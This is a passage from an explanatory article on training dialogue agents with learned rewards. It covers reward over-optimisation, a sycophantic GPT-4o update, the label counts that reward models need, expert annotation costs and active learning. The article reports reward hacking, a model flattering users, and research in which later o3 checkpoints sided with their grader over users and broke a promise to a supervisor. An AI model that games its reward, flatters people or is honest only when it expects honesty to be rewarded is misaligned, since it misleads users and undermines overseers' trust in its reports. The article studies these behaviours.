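| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. When β is very small, it later replaces good replies with bad ones that score 0.02 points higher on the learned reward. The reward keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

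### How quickly does over-optimisation set in?

Annotators judge replies or dialogues that the agent produced before training. As the agent changes, the reward model has to score dialogues unlike any that were labeled, and its errors are likely to be largest on these. Training also makes overestimates more common, because the agent learns to repeat whatever the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to predict which of two replies it scored higher. They then optimised replies against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates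 n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

The true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels both improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences hardly better than chance.

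*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave no simple rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point, the agent needs more labels before it can safely move further.

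They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons to test the part of the rule about labels, and treated the scores from a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true scores. Curves based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a curve based on M itself explained only 57%. Curves based on log M fitted almost as well as those based on √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy.

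Extra labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, is 2.5 for 600 comparisons and 3.6 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 40%. Raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured gains don't follow these ratios exactly. Aouad and colleagues chose among replies from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they left tests with human labels to future work.

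Some imperfect rewards do no harm, and others lower quality from the start, without an initial rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount. It still ranks the replies correctly, so optimisation does no harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a fall from the start in a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, its accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

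### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

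A small change in weights can reverse which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose the main signal gives 2 points to a reply that corrects the user and 1 point to a reply that agrees with a mistake, while the thumbs signal, with weight w, gives them −1 and +1. The total rewards are then 2 − w for correcting the user and 1 + w for agreeing. At w = 0.4, correcting the user earns 1.6 and agreeing earns 1.4, but at w = 0.6 these totals are swapped.

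OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It tried the update on a small number of users, but it judged the results partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial could share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

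We can't tell how much of the change the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Neither this account nor the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, though the earlier post says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Shapira and colleagues explain how such a signal could have this effect. When a user states a false belief, light training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the share of replies that agreed before training. This is 0.25 if the model agreed half the time, but only 0.01 if it agreed 1% of the time, so a model that is already confident about the facts changes much less. With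 strong training, the average reward no longer reliably predicts whether agreement will become more common, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase it even if most agreeing replies score badly.

### Models that side with their grader

In the sycophancy case, the model may simply have picked up a habit that the reward encouraged. A model could also learn to recognise the process that scores it and aim directly for a high score, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

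The researchers therefore created a conflict between the grader's preferences and users' preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents saying that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents saying the opposite. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over users'. The method mostly worked on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, but it worked less well on the one trained to please users.

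They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or (invented) European laws. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two of the others against each other. This suggests that later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents stated.

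In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore very honest when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. An honesty test under those conditions would have made it look better behaved than the early version.

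This is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader, but weaker evidence about the cause. The increase was smaller or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests, and the researchers could not explain why. They considered other explanations for the results, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for them. The experiments also used coding tasks rather than conversations with customers, so they don't show how often a dialogue agent trained on a learned reward would do the same.

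### Which remedies need more labels?

The divergence penalty requires no new labels during training, but developers must choose β. In the three-reply example, if they chose it by average reward alone, they would pick the smallest value, which gives the worst policy. To find the best value, they need independent judgements of the trained agents' outputs.

The penalty may also be no better than stopping training early. In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Staying close to the starting model can even do harm. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that a more cautious first stage of training on fixed data could lead to more exploitation of the reward when the model later learned from its own replies.

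Developers can also use the existing labels to fit several reward models, called an ensemble, and take the average or the lowest of their scores. If three models give a strange reply 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63, but using the lowest score, 0.2, removes most of the agent's incentive to write it. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes earlier findings that ensembles work better when their models differ from the first stage of language training onwards, rather than only in the final fitting to preferences. Disagreement between reward models fitted from the same language model was only weakly related to their actual errors. An ensemble cannot correct a preference for flattery that is already in the labels.

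Developers can deal with the unfamiliar dialogues directly by collecting new labels. After each round of training, they collect judgements of the new agent's replies, refit the reward model and train the agent again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds, with new comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. The comparisons again came from a large reward model instead of human judges.

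After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model had negative true scores. After four rounds, the scores stayed positive even at large distances if each round restarted from the original model. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, so the improvement did not come just from more data. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Continuing from the previous policy was riskier, because badly over-optimised policies often failed to recover.

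Combining the reward models from all four rounds was not clearly better than using only the latest one when the models were small (70 million weights). With 160 million weights, these ensembles came close to the results from pooled labels. But they also needed new labels from every round, so they didn't reduce the amount of annotation.

Fresh labels are therefore the most direct remedy of the three, but developers have to pay for them again each time the agent changes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. New labels also don't help with a bias that the annotators share. Shapira and colleagues instead suggest subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. This avoids another round of preference labels, but someone still has to identify the false beliefs and the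 replies that agree with them.

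## Why does the cost of labels grow with the feature space?

The cost of each round of labelling is a product of four numbers:

cost = dialogues × judgements per dialogue × labellers per judgement × price per judgement

Ultes and colleagues used 200 bus calls from the LEGO corpus, with an average of 24.4 turns each. Three experts judged every turn, which made 14,655 judgements in total. A single success label per call would have required 200.

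The feature space is the set of all feature vectors that can occur. It affects the cost of labels mainly by changing how many labelled dialogues are needed. A reward model that uses more features has more to learn, so it usually needs more of them.

Features have a separate cost if people must annotate them:

feature cost = dialogues scored × annotated features per dialogue × price per feature

When a feature has to be annotated by hand, like the measure of understanding for Walker's email agent, developers pay for it in every dialogue that the model scores. Suppose they buy reward labels for 500 dialogues at 10 cents each, and then train an agent in 5,000 more. If each dialogue has five hand-annotated features, also at 10 cents each, the reward labels cost $50 and the features cost $2,750. Most later systems use features that software computes, so adding another hundred raises costs only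 when someone has to fit the model.

### How many labels does each feature need?

A reward model with no features can only predict the average label. If labels vary around the true average with variance σ², the average of n labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A weighted sum of d features has d weights to estimate. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the error in each weight adds about σ²/n, so the total is

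excess error ≈ σ² × d / n

This is how much larger the model's squared error is than it would be with the best possible weights. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that ordinary regression follows this formula under fairly mild conditions, as long as n is much larger than d. It also proves that no other method can guarantee a much lower error unless developers know something about the weights in advance.

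Rearranging the formula gives the number of labels:

n ≈ σ² × d / excess error

If the noise variance is 1, meaning labels are typically off by one rating point, and the target excess error is 0.05, each feature needs 20 labels. Walker's email reward, with four features, would need about 80 labels. The shorter Cambridge restaurant vector, with 74 features, would need about 1,480, and the longer one, with 617 features, would need about 12,340.

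With too few labels, the error is much larger than this approximation gives. For normally distributed features, the exact excess error is σ² × d / (n − d − 1). With 617 features and 700 labels, it is 617 / 82 = 7.5, so predictions on a five-point scale would typically be off by almost three points, which is worse than always guessing 3.

Real dialogue features can require even more labels. Georgila's linear models of flight-booking calls used 16 features. Based on their error with 500 training calls, the exact formula predicts an error of about 1.5 with 100 calls, but Georgila measured 1.79. Mourtada showed that normally distributed features are almost the easiest case, which may be one reason for the gap. Regression needs more labels when a few unusual dialogues have a large influence on the weights.

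Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) explain in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the error of a reward fitted to preference comparisons is also proportional to d/n, so twice as many features require twice as many comparisons to keep the same error. They call the high cost of human labels a major obstacle, since the features often far outnumber the comparisons.

### What if the features interact?

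In a weighted sum, each feature has the same effect in every dialogue, so the sum can't represent that asking "did you say English?" is sensible on a noisy line but tedious on a clear one. Developers can fix this by adding a feature for each pair of existing features, such as "noisy line and confirmation". The most flexible model is a table with a separate reward for every combination of features. With k yes/no features, the table has 2ᵏ cells, and each cell needs its own 20 labels to reach the same target.

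| Yes/no features | Labels for a weighted sum | With all pairs added | For a table of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 200 | 320 |
| 16 | 320 | 2,720 | 1.3 million |
| 74 | 1,480 | 55,500 | about 4 × 10²³ |
| 617 | 12,340 | 3.8 million | about 10¹⁸⁷ |

Most of these combinations would never occur in a real dialogue, so the last column exaggerates. Still, even the pairs soon become unaffordable.

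Features such as confidence scores can take any value, so a table can't list them all. Developers could instead assume only that similar dialogues have similar rewards. The statistician Charles Stone worked out in 1982 how fast a model can learn under assumptions like this. According to *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018), the best achievable squared error is then proportional to

n^(−2/(2 + d))

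With d features, halving the error therefore takes 2^((2 + d)/2) times as many labels. That is 8 times as many with 4 features, 512 times with 16 and about 275 billion times with 74. For a weighted sum, the factor is 2 however many features there are.

The number of labels needed grows rapidly with the number of features, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With many features, two dialogues can differ in so many ways that almost every new dialogue is unlike all the labelled ones. If developers divide the range of each feature into ten parts, 4 features give 10,000 boxes and 16 features give 10¹⁶, nearly all of which will contain no labelled dialogue. No method, including neural networks, can beat Stone's rate, so the only way to avoid the curse is to make further assumptions about the structure of the function being learned, as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized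 deep neural network regression* (2025) points out.

### Why did 617 features work with 1,000 dialogues?

The restaurant classifier of Su and colleagues predicted success usefully well with far fewer labels than these calculations require. It took 617 numbers per turn as input and had about 275,000 weights. Su and colleagues trained it on 1,000 labelled dialogues and used another 1,000 to prevent overfitting. The total of 2,000 is a sixth of what the formula requires for a weighted sum of 617 features.

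The raw number of features is a poor guide to how many labels a model needs. When Su and colleagues compared a 617-feature vector with a 74-feature one in 2018, the classifier did slightly better with the longer vector. If the number of features determined how many labels were needed, the shorter vector should have done much better with so little data.

The 617 numbers can't vary independently. The 21 numbers for the type of user utterance are always twenty zeros and a single 1, and the probabilities for each search criterion add up to 1. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) explains that if the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, the error depends on the dimension of that surface and not on the number of features. The network also uses the same weights at every turn, so it doesn't have to learn what a request for a phone number means separately for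 each turn.

Many features may also be irrelevant to the reward. If only k of the d weights differ from zero, Yao and colleagues show that the best possible error is proportional to k × log(d/k) / n. With 617 features of which ten matter, k × log(d/k) is about 41, so the model might need a fifteenth as many labels (the exact ratio depends on constants the formula omits). But nobody knows which ten matter, and there are about 2 × 10²¹ possible sets, too many to try. Developers can instead penalize the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues proved that this works almost as well if the features meet certain conditions, and it reduced the number of comparisons needed in their experiments with language-model data.

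More labels are needed when they are noisy, because the number required is proportional to σ². Labels from people contain errors, unlike the simulator's. If 30% of success labels are wrong at random, a completed task has a 70% chance of being labeled a success and a failed one has a 30% chance, so every feature appears to have only 40% of its real effect. Measuring this smaller effect with the same relative precision takes about 1 / 0.4² ≈ 6 times as many labels.

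Developers could reduce the noise by having several people label each dialogue, but this is often a bad use of the budget. Say that half of the noise variance comes from labellers' errors and the other half from real differences between dialogues that the features don't capture. With 74 features and a budget of 3,000 judgements, the options are:

| Dialogues | Labellers per dialogue | Noise variance | Excess error |
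|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 | 0.049 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.025 |

Labelling three times as many dialogues, with one label each, halves the error because it averages out both kinds of noise. Having several people label each dialogue makes more sense when the dialogues themselves are expensive, for example because developers have to pay the callers. Developers also need more than one label for some dialogues to find out how much people disagree.

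The formula counts independent labels, but ratings of neighbouring turns are not independent. If the errors in any two ratings from the same bus call had a correlation of 0.5, the 4,885 turns would be only as informative as about 380 independent ones. This is one reason labelling every turn is less useful than the number of labels suggests.

The formula also assumes that the model will score the same kinds of dialogue that people labelled. If the agent apologises in ten of 1,000 labelled dialogues, the estimated effect of an apology rests on ten labels and has a squared error of about 0.1. This hardly matters for similar dialogues, since only 1% of them contain an apology. But if the model overestimates the effect, training will make the agent apologise all the time. The error then adds 0.1 to the squared error in every dialogue, which is twice the target for the whole model. If the agent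 never apologised in the labelled dialogues, labelling more dialogues like them would not help to estimate the effect of an apology.

The simulated calls came from policies that Su and colleagues had trained from scratch, so the calls included both clumsy and competent agents and covered the restaurant task well. They covered real callers' reasons for hanging up much less well.

### A chatbot with 1,458 features

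MILABOT, a chatbot entered in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize competition, shows how noise and coverage can matter more than the number of labels. It talked with Alexa users about any topic they liked. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban et al., 2017) describes how several programs each proposed a reply and a policy picked one, using 1,458 features of the conversation and the proposed reply. These features included the average meaning of the words, the words the two had in common, and whether the reply contained "thanks".

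The researchers collected 199,678 labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers read the end of a conversation and rated four possible replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings, using 137,549 of the labels for training and the rest for tuning and testing. A weighted sum of the features would have needed only about 29,000 labels, at 20 per feature.

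Despite this, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the workers' ratings. The mean squared error was 1.10, compared with 1.30 for always predicting the average, so the network explained about 15% of the variance. A shortage of labels was probably not the main problem. Larger and smaller networks did worse, and people often disagree about which replies are appropriate.

The labels were also biased. Workers gave high ratings to replies that fit almost any conversation, which may be acceptable once but become tiresome when a chatbot repeats them. The researchers corrected this by hand, for instance by changing every 5 to a 4 for four of the programs that produced such replies. Collecting more ratings would not have revealed the problem, because each worker rated single replies and never saw the repetition.

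### A reward fitted to users' scores

The developers wanted to maximise the score from 1 to 5 that Alexa users could give at the end of a conversation. They had only 4,340 conversations with a score, so they fitted a much smaller reward model, a linear regression with 23 features. Some of these were the first network's predictions of how workers would rate the reply. Others included the length of the conversation, the user's mood, and signs of confusion such as a very short utterance containing "what". They thus used the plentiful worker labels to compress 1,458 features into a few, and the scarce user scores to fit the smaller model.

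The predictions were still poor. On 1,085 held-out conversations, the mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average, and the rank correlation with users' scores was 0.19. Serban and colleagues attribute this to having very little training data and to scores that depended on many things besides reply quality, including speech recognition errors, the user's mood and whether the user was a child.

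The formula suggests that the second reason mattered far more for this model. With 23 features and 3,255 training conversations, the excess error is only about 0.7% of the noise variance, so even unlimited similar conversations would have barely improved the predictions unless the researchers had also used them to fit more informative features.

The scores also covered only some users, because giving one was optional. The researchers suspect that many who left without giving a score were dissatisfied. The reward model therefore had few examples of the conversations that an agent most needs to avoid.

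Serban and colleagues then tested six policies with real users, about 200 for each policy:

| How the policy chose replies | Average user score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Highest predicted rating by workers | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Fitted directly to the reward model | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning on users' actual scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
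| Reinforcement learning on predicted worker ratings | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

Neither policy trained on the reward model beat the fixed rule. The best policy used the workers' ratings as its reward and was trained in a simulation built from recorded conversations. Its lead was statistically significant but may not have been robust. Two later tests compared it with the policy trained on users' actual scores. It scored 2.92 against 3.06 in the first and 3.06 against 3.03 in the second, and neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that the users had changed, since the summer holidays were ending and more people had tried rival chatbots.

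The labels alone don't explain the winning score, since the policy that picked the reply with the highest predicted rating used the same labels and scored 2.80. But the experiment shows that 4,340 scores of what the developers wanted were less useful, at least at first, than 200,000 ratings of something related.

### When a language model supplies the features

A reward model built on a language model computes thousands of features itself. If its final hidden layer has 8,000 features, the rule of 20 labels per feature would require 160,000 labels. But Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 reward models on 6,766 pairs of replies, and several scored above 90% on RewardBench.

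Earlier training on huge amounts of text probably reduces the number of labels needed. A language model that can already write a helpful reply must represent much of what distinguishes helpful replies from unhelpful ones, so the labels mainly have to show which of these distinctions people care about. This kind of structure lets a model escape the curse of dimensionality, so the size of the feature space is now a poor guide to how many labels developers need.

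It does not make each label cheaper. As agents take on professional work and longer tasks, the price per judgement rises.

### What does an expert's judgement cost?

Crowdworkers are cheap when the task is short. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling a TikTok comment as hateful or not cost 8.3 cents. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowdworkers label the opinions in one example cost £0.41, or about 14 pence per person.

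Lawyers cost far more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements from lawyers on legal documents that a language model had written. They valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, using rates of $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on which organisation supplied the lawyer. The total is an estimate because many of the lawyers worked for free. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and adds that some tasks take several hours.

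Applying these prices to the earlier examples gives:

| Price per judgement | 80 labels | 1,480 labels | 12,340 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, $0.083 | $7 | $123 | $1,024 |
| Lawyer, $15.80 | $1,264 | $23,384 | $194,972 |
| Oncologist, one hour at $500 | $40,000 | $740,000 | $6.2 million |

A project can afford a wasteful set of features if its labels are crowdsourced, but not if they come from doctors. There may also be too few experts available at any price.

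The cost also depends on what developers ask the experts to do. Yang and colleagues had the lawyers judge documents in two ways, by scoring each one against a detailed list of criteria and by choosing the better of two. The researchers had designed three versions of the documents to differ in quality. Comparisons took less than half the time and produced less noisy labels. They put the better version first in 67% of cases, while scores did so in only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The result might differ with other lists of criteria, or with documents whose quality varies more naturally.

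### Longer dialogues cost more to judge

Annotators have to read a whole dialogue before they can judge it. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators recorded what users wanted in 288 multi-turn dialogues, taking 4.08 hours on average with 73% accuracy. In a shorter format, the task took 2.92 hours and accuracy rose to 84%. The annotators labeled users' preferences rather than the quality of the dialogues, but both tasks require reading. Length can therefore raise the cost of labels because each one takes more time and more are needed to make up for errors.

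Computer-use tasks are not dialogues, but they show how much work a label can take when annotators have a lot to inspect. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people check whether each of 1,019 agent runs had succeeded. Annotators had to look at every screenshot and action in runs of up to 100 steps, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, for what was mostly a single yes-or-no label. Failed runs were also markedly longer than successful ones, so the examples needed to train a reward model to recognise failure took the most work to label.

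Labelling each turn in detail is even more work. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) studied how well language models respond to people's emotions. Eleven participants had 200 conversations with chatbots, then went back over each turn and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once for what the chatbot had done and once for what they would have preferred. They also read an alternative reply, wrote a better one and compared all three. That is more than 20 judgements per turn, so even a five-turn conversation, the minimum length, required over 100.

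This much work could also lead people to keep their conversations short. Lubrano and colleagues set no maximum length, but participants had to label every turn in the same session, so each further turn meant more work. If people do keep conversations short for this reason, the data used to fit a reward model will contain few examples of an agent forgetting what the user said twenty turns earlier.

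## How can an agent be trained with fewer labels?

A reward model improves little from a label it could have predicted. Active learning therefore asks people for a label only when the model's prediction is uncertain. Su and colleagues tried this in 2016 on their telephone system for Cambridge restaurants. They trained the reward model and the policy together on the same calls from paid users.

### Compressing a call to 64 numbers

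The reward model compares each new call with earlier ones, so it needs a description of the same length for every call. An encoder-decoder neural network provides it. The encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the 74 numerical features of each turn and produces 32 numbers per direction. Averaging these over all turns gives 64 numbers for the whole call. The decoder reconstructs the features of every turn from these 64 numbers alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and reconstructed features.

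This training needs no labels, because the input is also the correct output. It does need recorded calls, so a team with a new system would have to collect some first. Su and colleagues used 8,565 calls from paid users.

### Deciding when to ask

A Gaussian process then predicts whether the call succeeded. It gives each call a hidden score, where high scores mean likely success, and assumes that similar calls have similar scores. The similarity of two calls d and d′ is

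k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

where ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between their 64 numbers, and p, l and σₙ are constants fitted to the data. At a distance of l, the first term is 61% of its maximum, and at 3l it is only 1%. The second term allows for noise in the ratings, so one careless answer among several similar calls has little effect.

For a new call, the process gives the score's mean μ and its variance σ². The variance is small if callers have already rated many similar calls. The probability of success is

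P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution. The system asks the caller for a rating only if this probability is between 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose two six-turn calls both have a mean score of 1.5:

| | Variance | P(success) | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles many rated calls | 0.4 | Φ(1.27) = 0.90 | The model counts it as a success | 20 − 6 = 14 |
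| Resembles few rated calls | 3 | Φ(0.75) = 0.77 | The system asks the caller | 14 if yes, −6 if no |

The caller's answer also becomes a new training example for the reward model. A call unlike any rated one has a mean near zero and so a probability near 0.5, so the system always asks about it. To get the model started, Su and colleagues had the system ask after every call at first, then narrowed the range of probabilities that prompt a question to 0.15 to 0.85 over the first 50 calls.

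### What the method saved and what it missed

Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, with 850 calls each. The system asked for a rating after 454 of the 2,550 calls, or about 150 times per policy. Policies trained directly on callers' ratings needed a rating after every call. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success in 90.9% (± 0.9) of calls with the active method and 87.1% (± 1.0) with the direct method, a significant difference.

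Surprisingly, the agent trained with fewer labels was better. Su and colleagues attribute this to the noise term, which makes the reward less sensitive to inconsistent ratings. The experiment can't show how much the choice of calls contributed, because it had no third group of policies trained with the same reward model but with ratings requested after randomly chosen calls.

The reward model was much better at recognising success than failure. Callers' ratings for the 2,096 calls without a request, which the researchers used only to check the model, show this:

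| Caller's rating | Calls | Model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,892 | nearly 100% |
| Failure | 204 | 52% |

The model labelled about 95% of these calls correctly, but labelling every call a success would have been correct 90% of the time. It labelled about 98 failures as successes, and each earned the agent 20 undeserved points. On average, a failed call in this group earned 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points before the penalty for turns, so the model roughly halved the extra reward for succeeding rather than failing.

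Su and colleagues attribute the low figure to the shortage of failures, since the policy kept improving. The query rule adds to the problem because the system doesn't request feedback when the model is confident that a failed call succeeded, so the model gets no correction. Developers could also request feedback on a random 5% of the confident calls. Here that would have meant about 105 more requests and revealed about five of the missed failures, enough to notice the problem but probably not to fix it.

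### Does the compression itself need labels?

The 64 numbers encode whatever helps to reconstruct a call, which may not be what matters for success. When Su and colleagues plotted them in 2018, call length was one of the most prominent patterns, and successful and failed calls overlapped. They also tested an alternative, a 32-number summary taken from inside a network trained to predict success. The network was trained on 1,000 labelled dialogues from a user simulator, and its summary clearly separated the simulated successes from the failures.

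In calls with paid users, both policies exceeded 80% reported success after about 200 calls. The policy with the supervised summary did slightly better early on, but the two were about equal by 300 calls. Su and colleagues therefore chose the unsupervised version for their other experiments, since it can learn from unlabelled real calls.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language-model assistants can choose which pairs of replies annotators compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats this as a problem of experimental design, in which each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible within a limited budget. Developers can also choose who compares each pair, because some annotators know more about a topic than others.

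If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information that a comparison gives about one weight is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.05 if one reply wins 95% of the time, so obvious choices are less informative. But two nearly identical replies are useless too, because their features don't differ. For a deep network, this formula is only an approximation, and the overview notes that researchers have not fully studied how good it is.

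*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with 100 small networks on top of one language model. The assistant, which has 9 billion weights, writes 16 replies to each prompt. Each small network predicts the probability that the first reply in a pair would be preferred to the second, and the program picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first reply a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them give it 50%, the variance is zero because the predictions are identical.

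The restaurant system could not make this distinction. It asked for a rating whenever the probability was near 0.5, even if callers had already rated many similar calls and disagreed about them.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", where choosing between them gives some information about which answer is right.

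An assistant trained with this method on fewer than 20,000 comparisons performed as well as one trained the usual way on 200,000, where all the comparisons come from the original model's replies. Active selection accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The new method also updated the reward model and the assistant after every 64 comparisons, and these frequent updates alone worked much better than the usual way. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of active selection had reported two- to fivefold reductions.

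They also predict that a million comparisons would be as effective as a billion with the usual method. This prediction extends the usual method's curve 5,000 times beyond the data, so it is far less reliable than the tenfold result. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated all the choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning method also assumes. Real annotators don't follow this formula exactly, so they would probably be harder to learn from. The same simulator also judged the finished assistants.

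### Is uncertainty the right thing to look for?

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs of replies to label. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote replies, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an assistant by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and, separately, to fit a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four tests for the assistant and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

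| How the pair was chosen | Replies to judge per prompt | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies that are both likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good reply, one likely bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
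| Large model's reply over small model's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse assistant than choosing at random did, and hardly changed the reward model. The successful rules instead select two replies that probably differ a lot in quality, while leaving some room for replies whose quality is still uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a cleaner training signal than two good replies that are hard to tell apart.

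With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better assistant than 60,000 random ones. More than half of the advantage in the full datasets comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the replies. On the maths test, the "good and bad" rule raised the score by 5.5 points, while random pairs raised it by 2.4.

The savings were much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. Random pairs already worked well, perhaps because they cover a wide variety of replies. The rule in the last row of the table, always preferring a large model's reply to a small model's, requires no annotation and produced the best assistant. But it produced the worst reward model, which fits this explanation because all the rule's examples come from the same two models. The rule also did much worse with two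 alternatives to DPO.

These savings are only in labels, because thirty models have to answer every prompt before the program can choose two replies for the judge. This makes sense if the judge is an expensive expert, but may not if it is a cheap AI model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when an assistant with up to 7 billion weights kept learning by DPO from its own new replies. It suggests that these replies are already varied enough, and that modern models have already learned so much that careful selection adds little. The experiments covered only one selection strategy, which picks prompts by uncertainty and then filters pairs by the gap in their rewards. The result doesn't contradict the label savings in the other two studies, but it shows that developers can't count on those savings.

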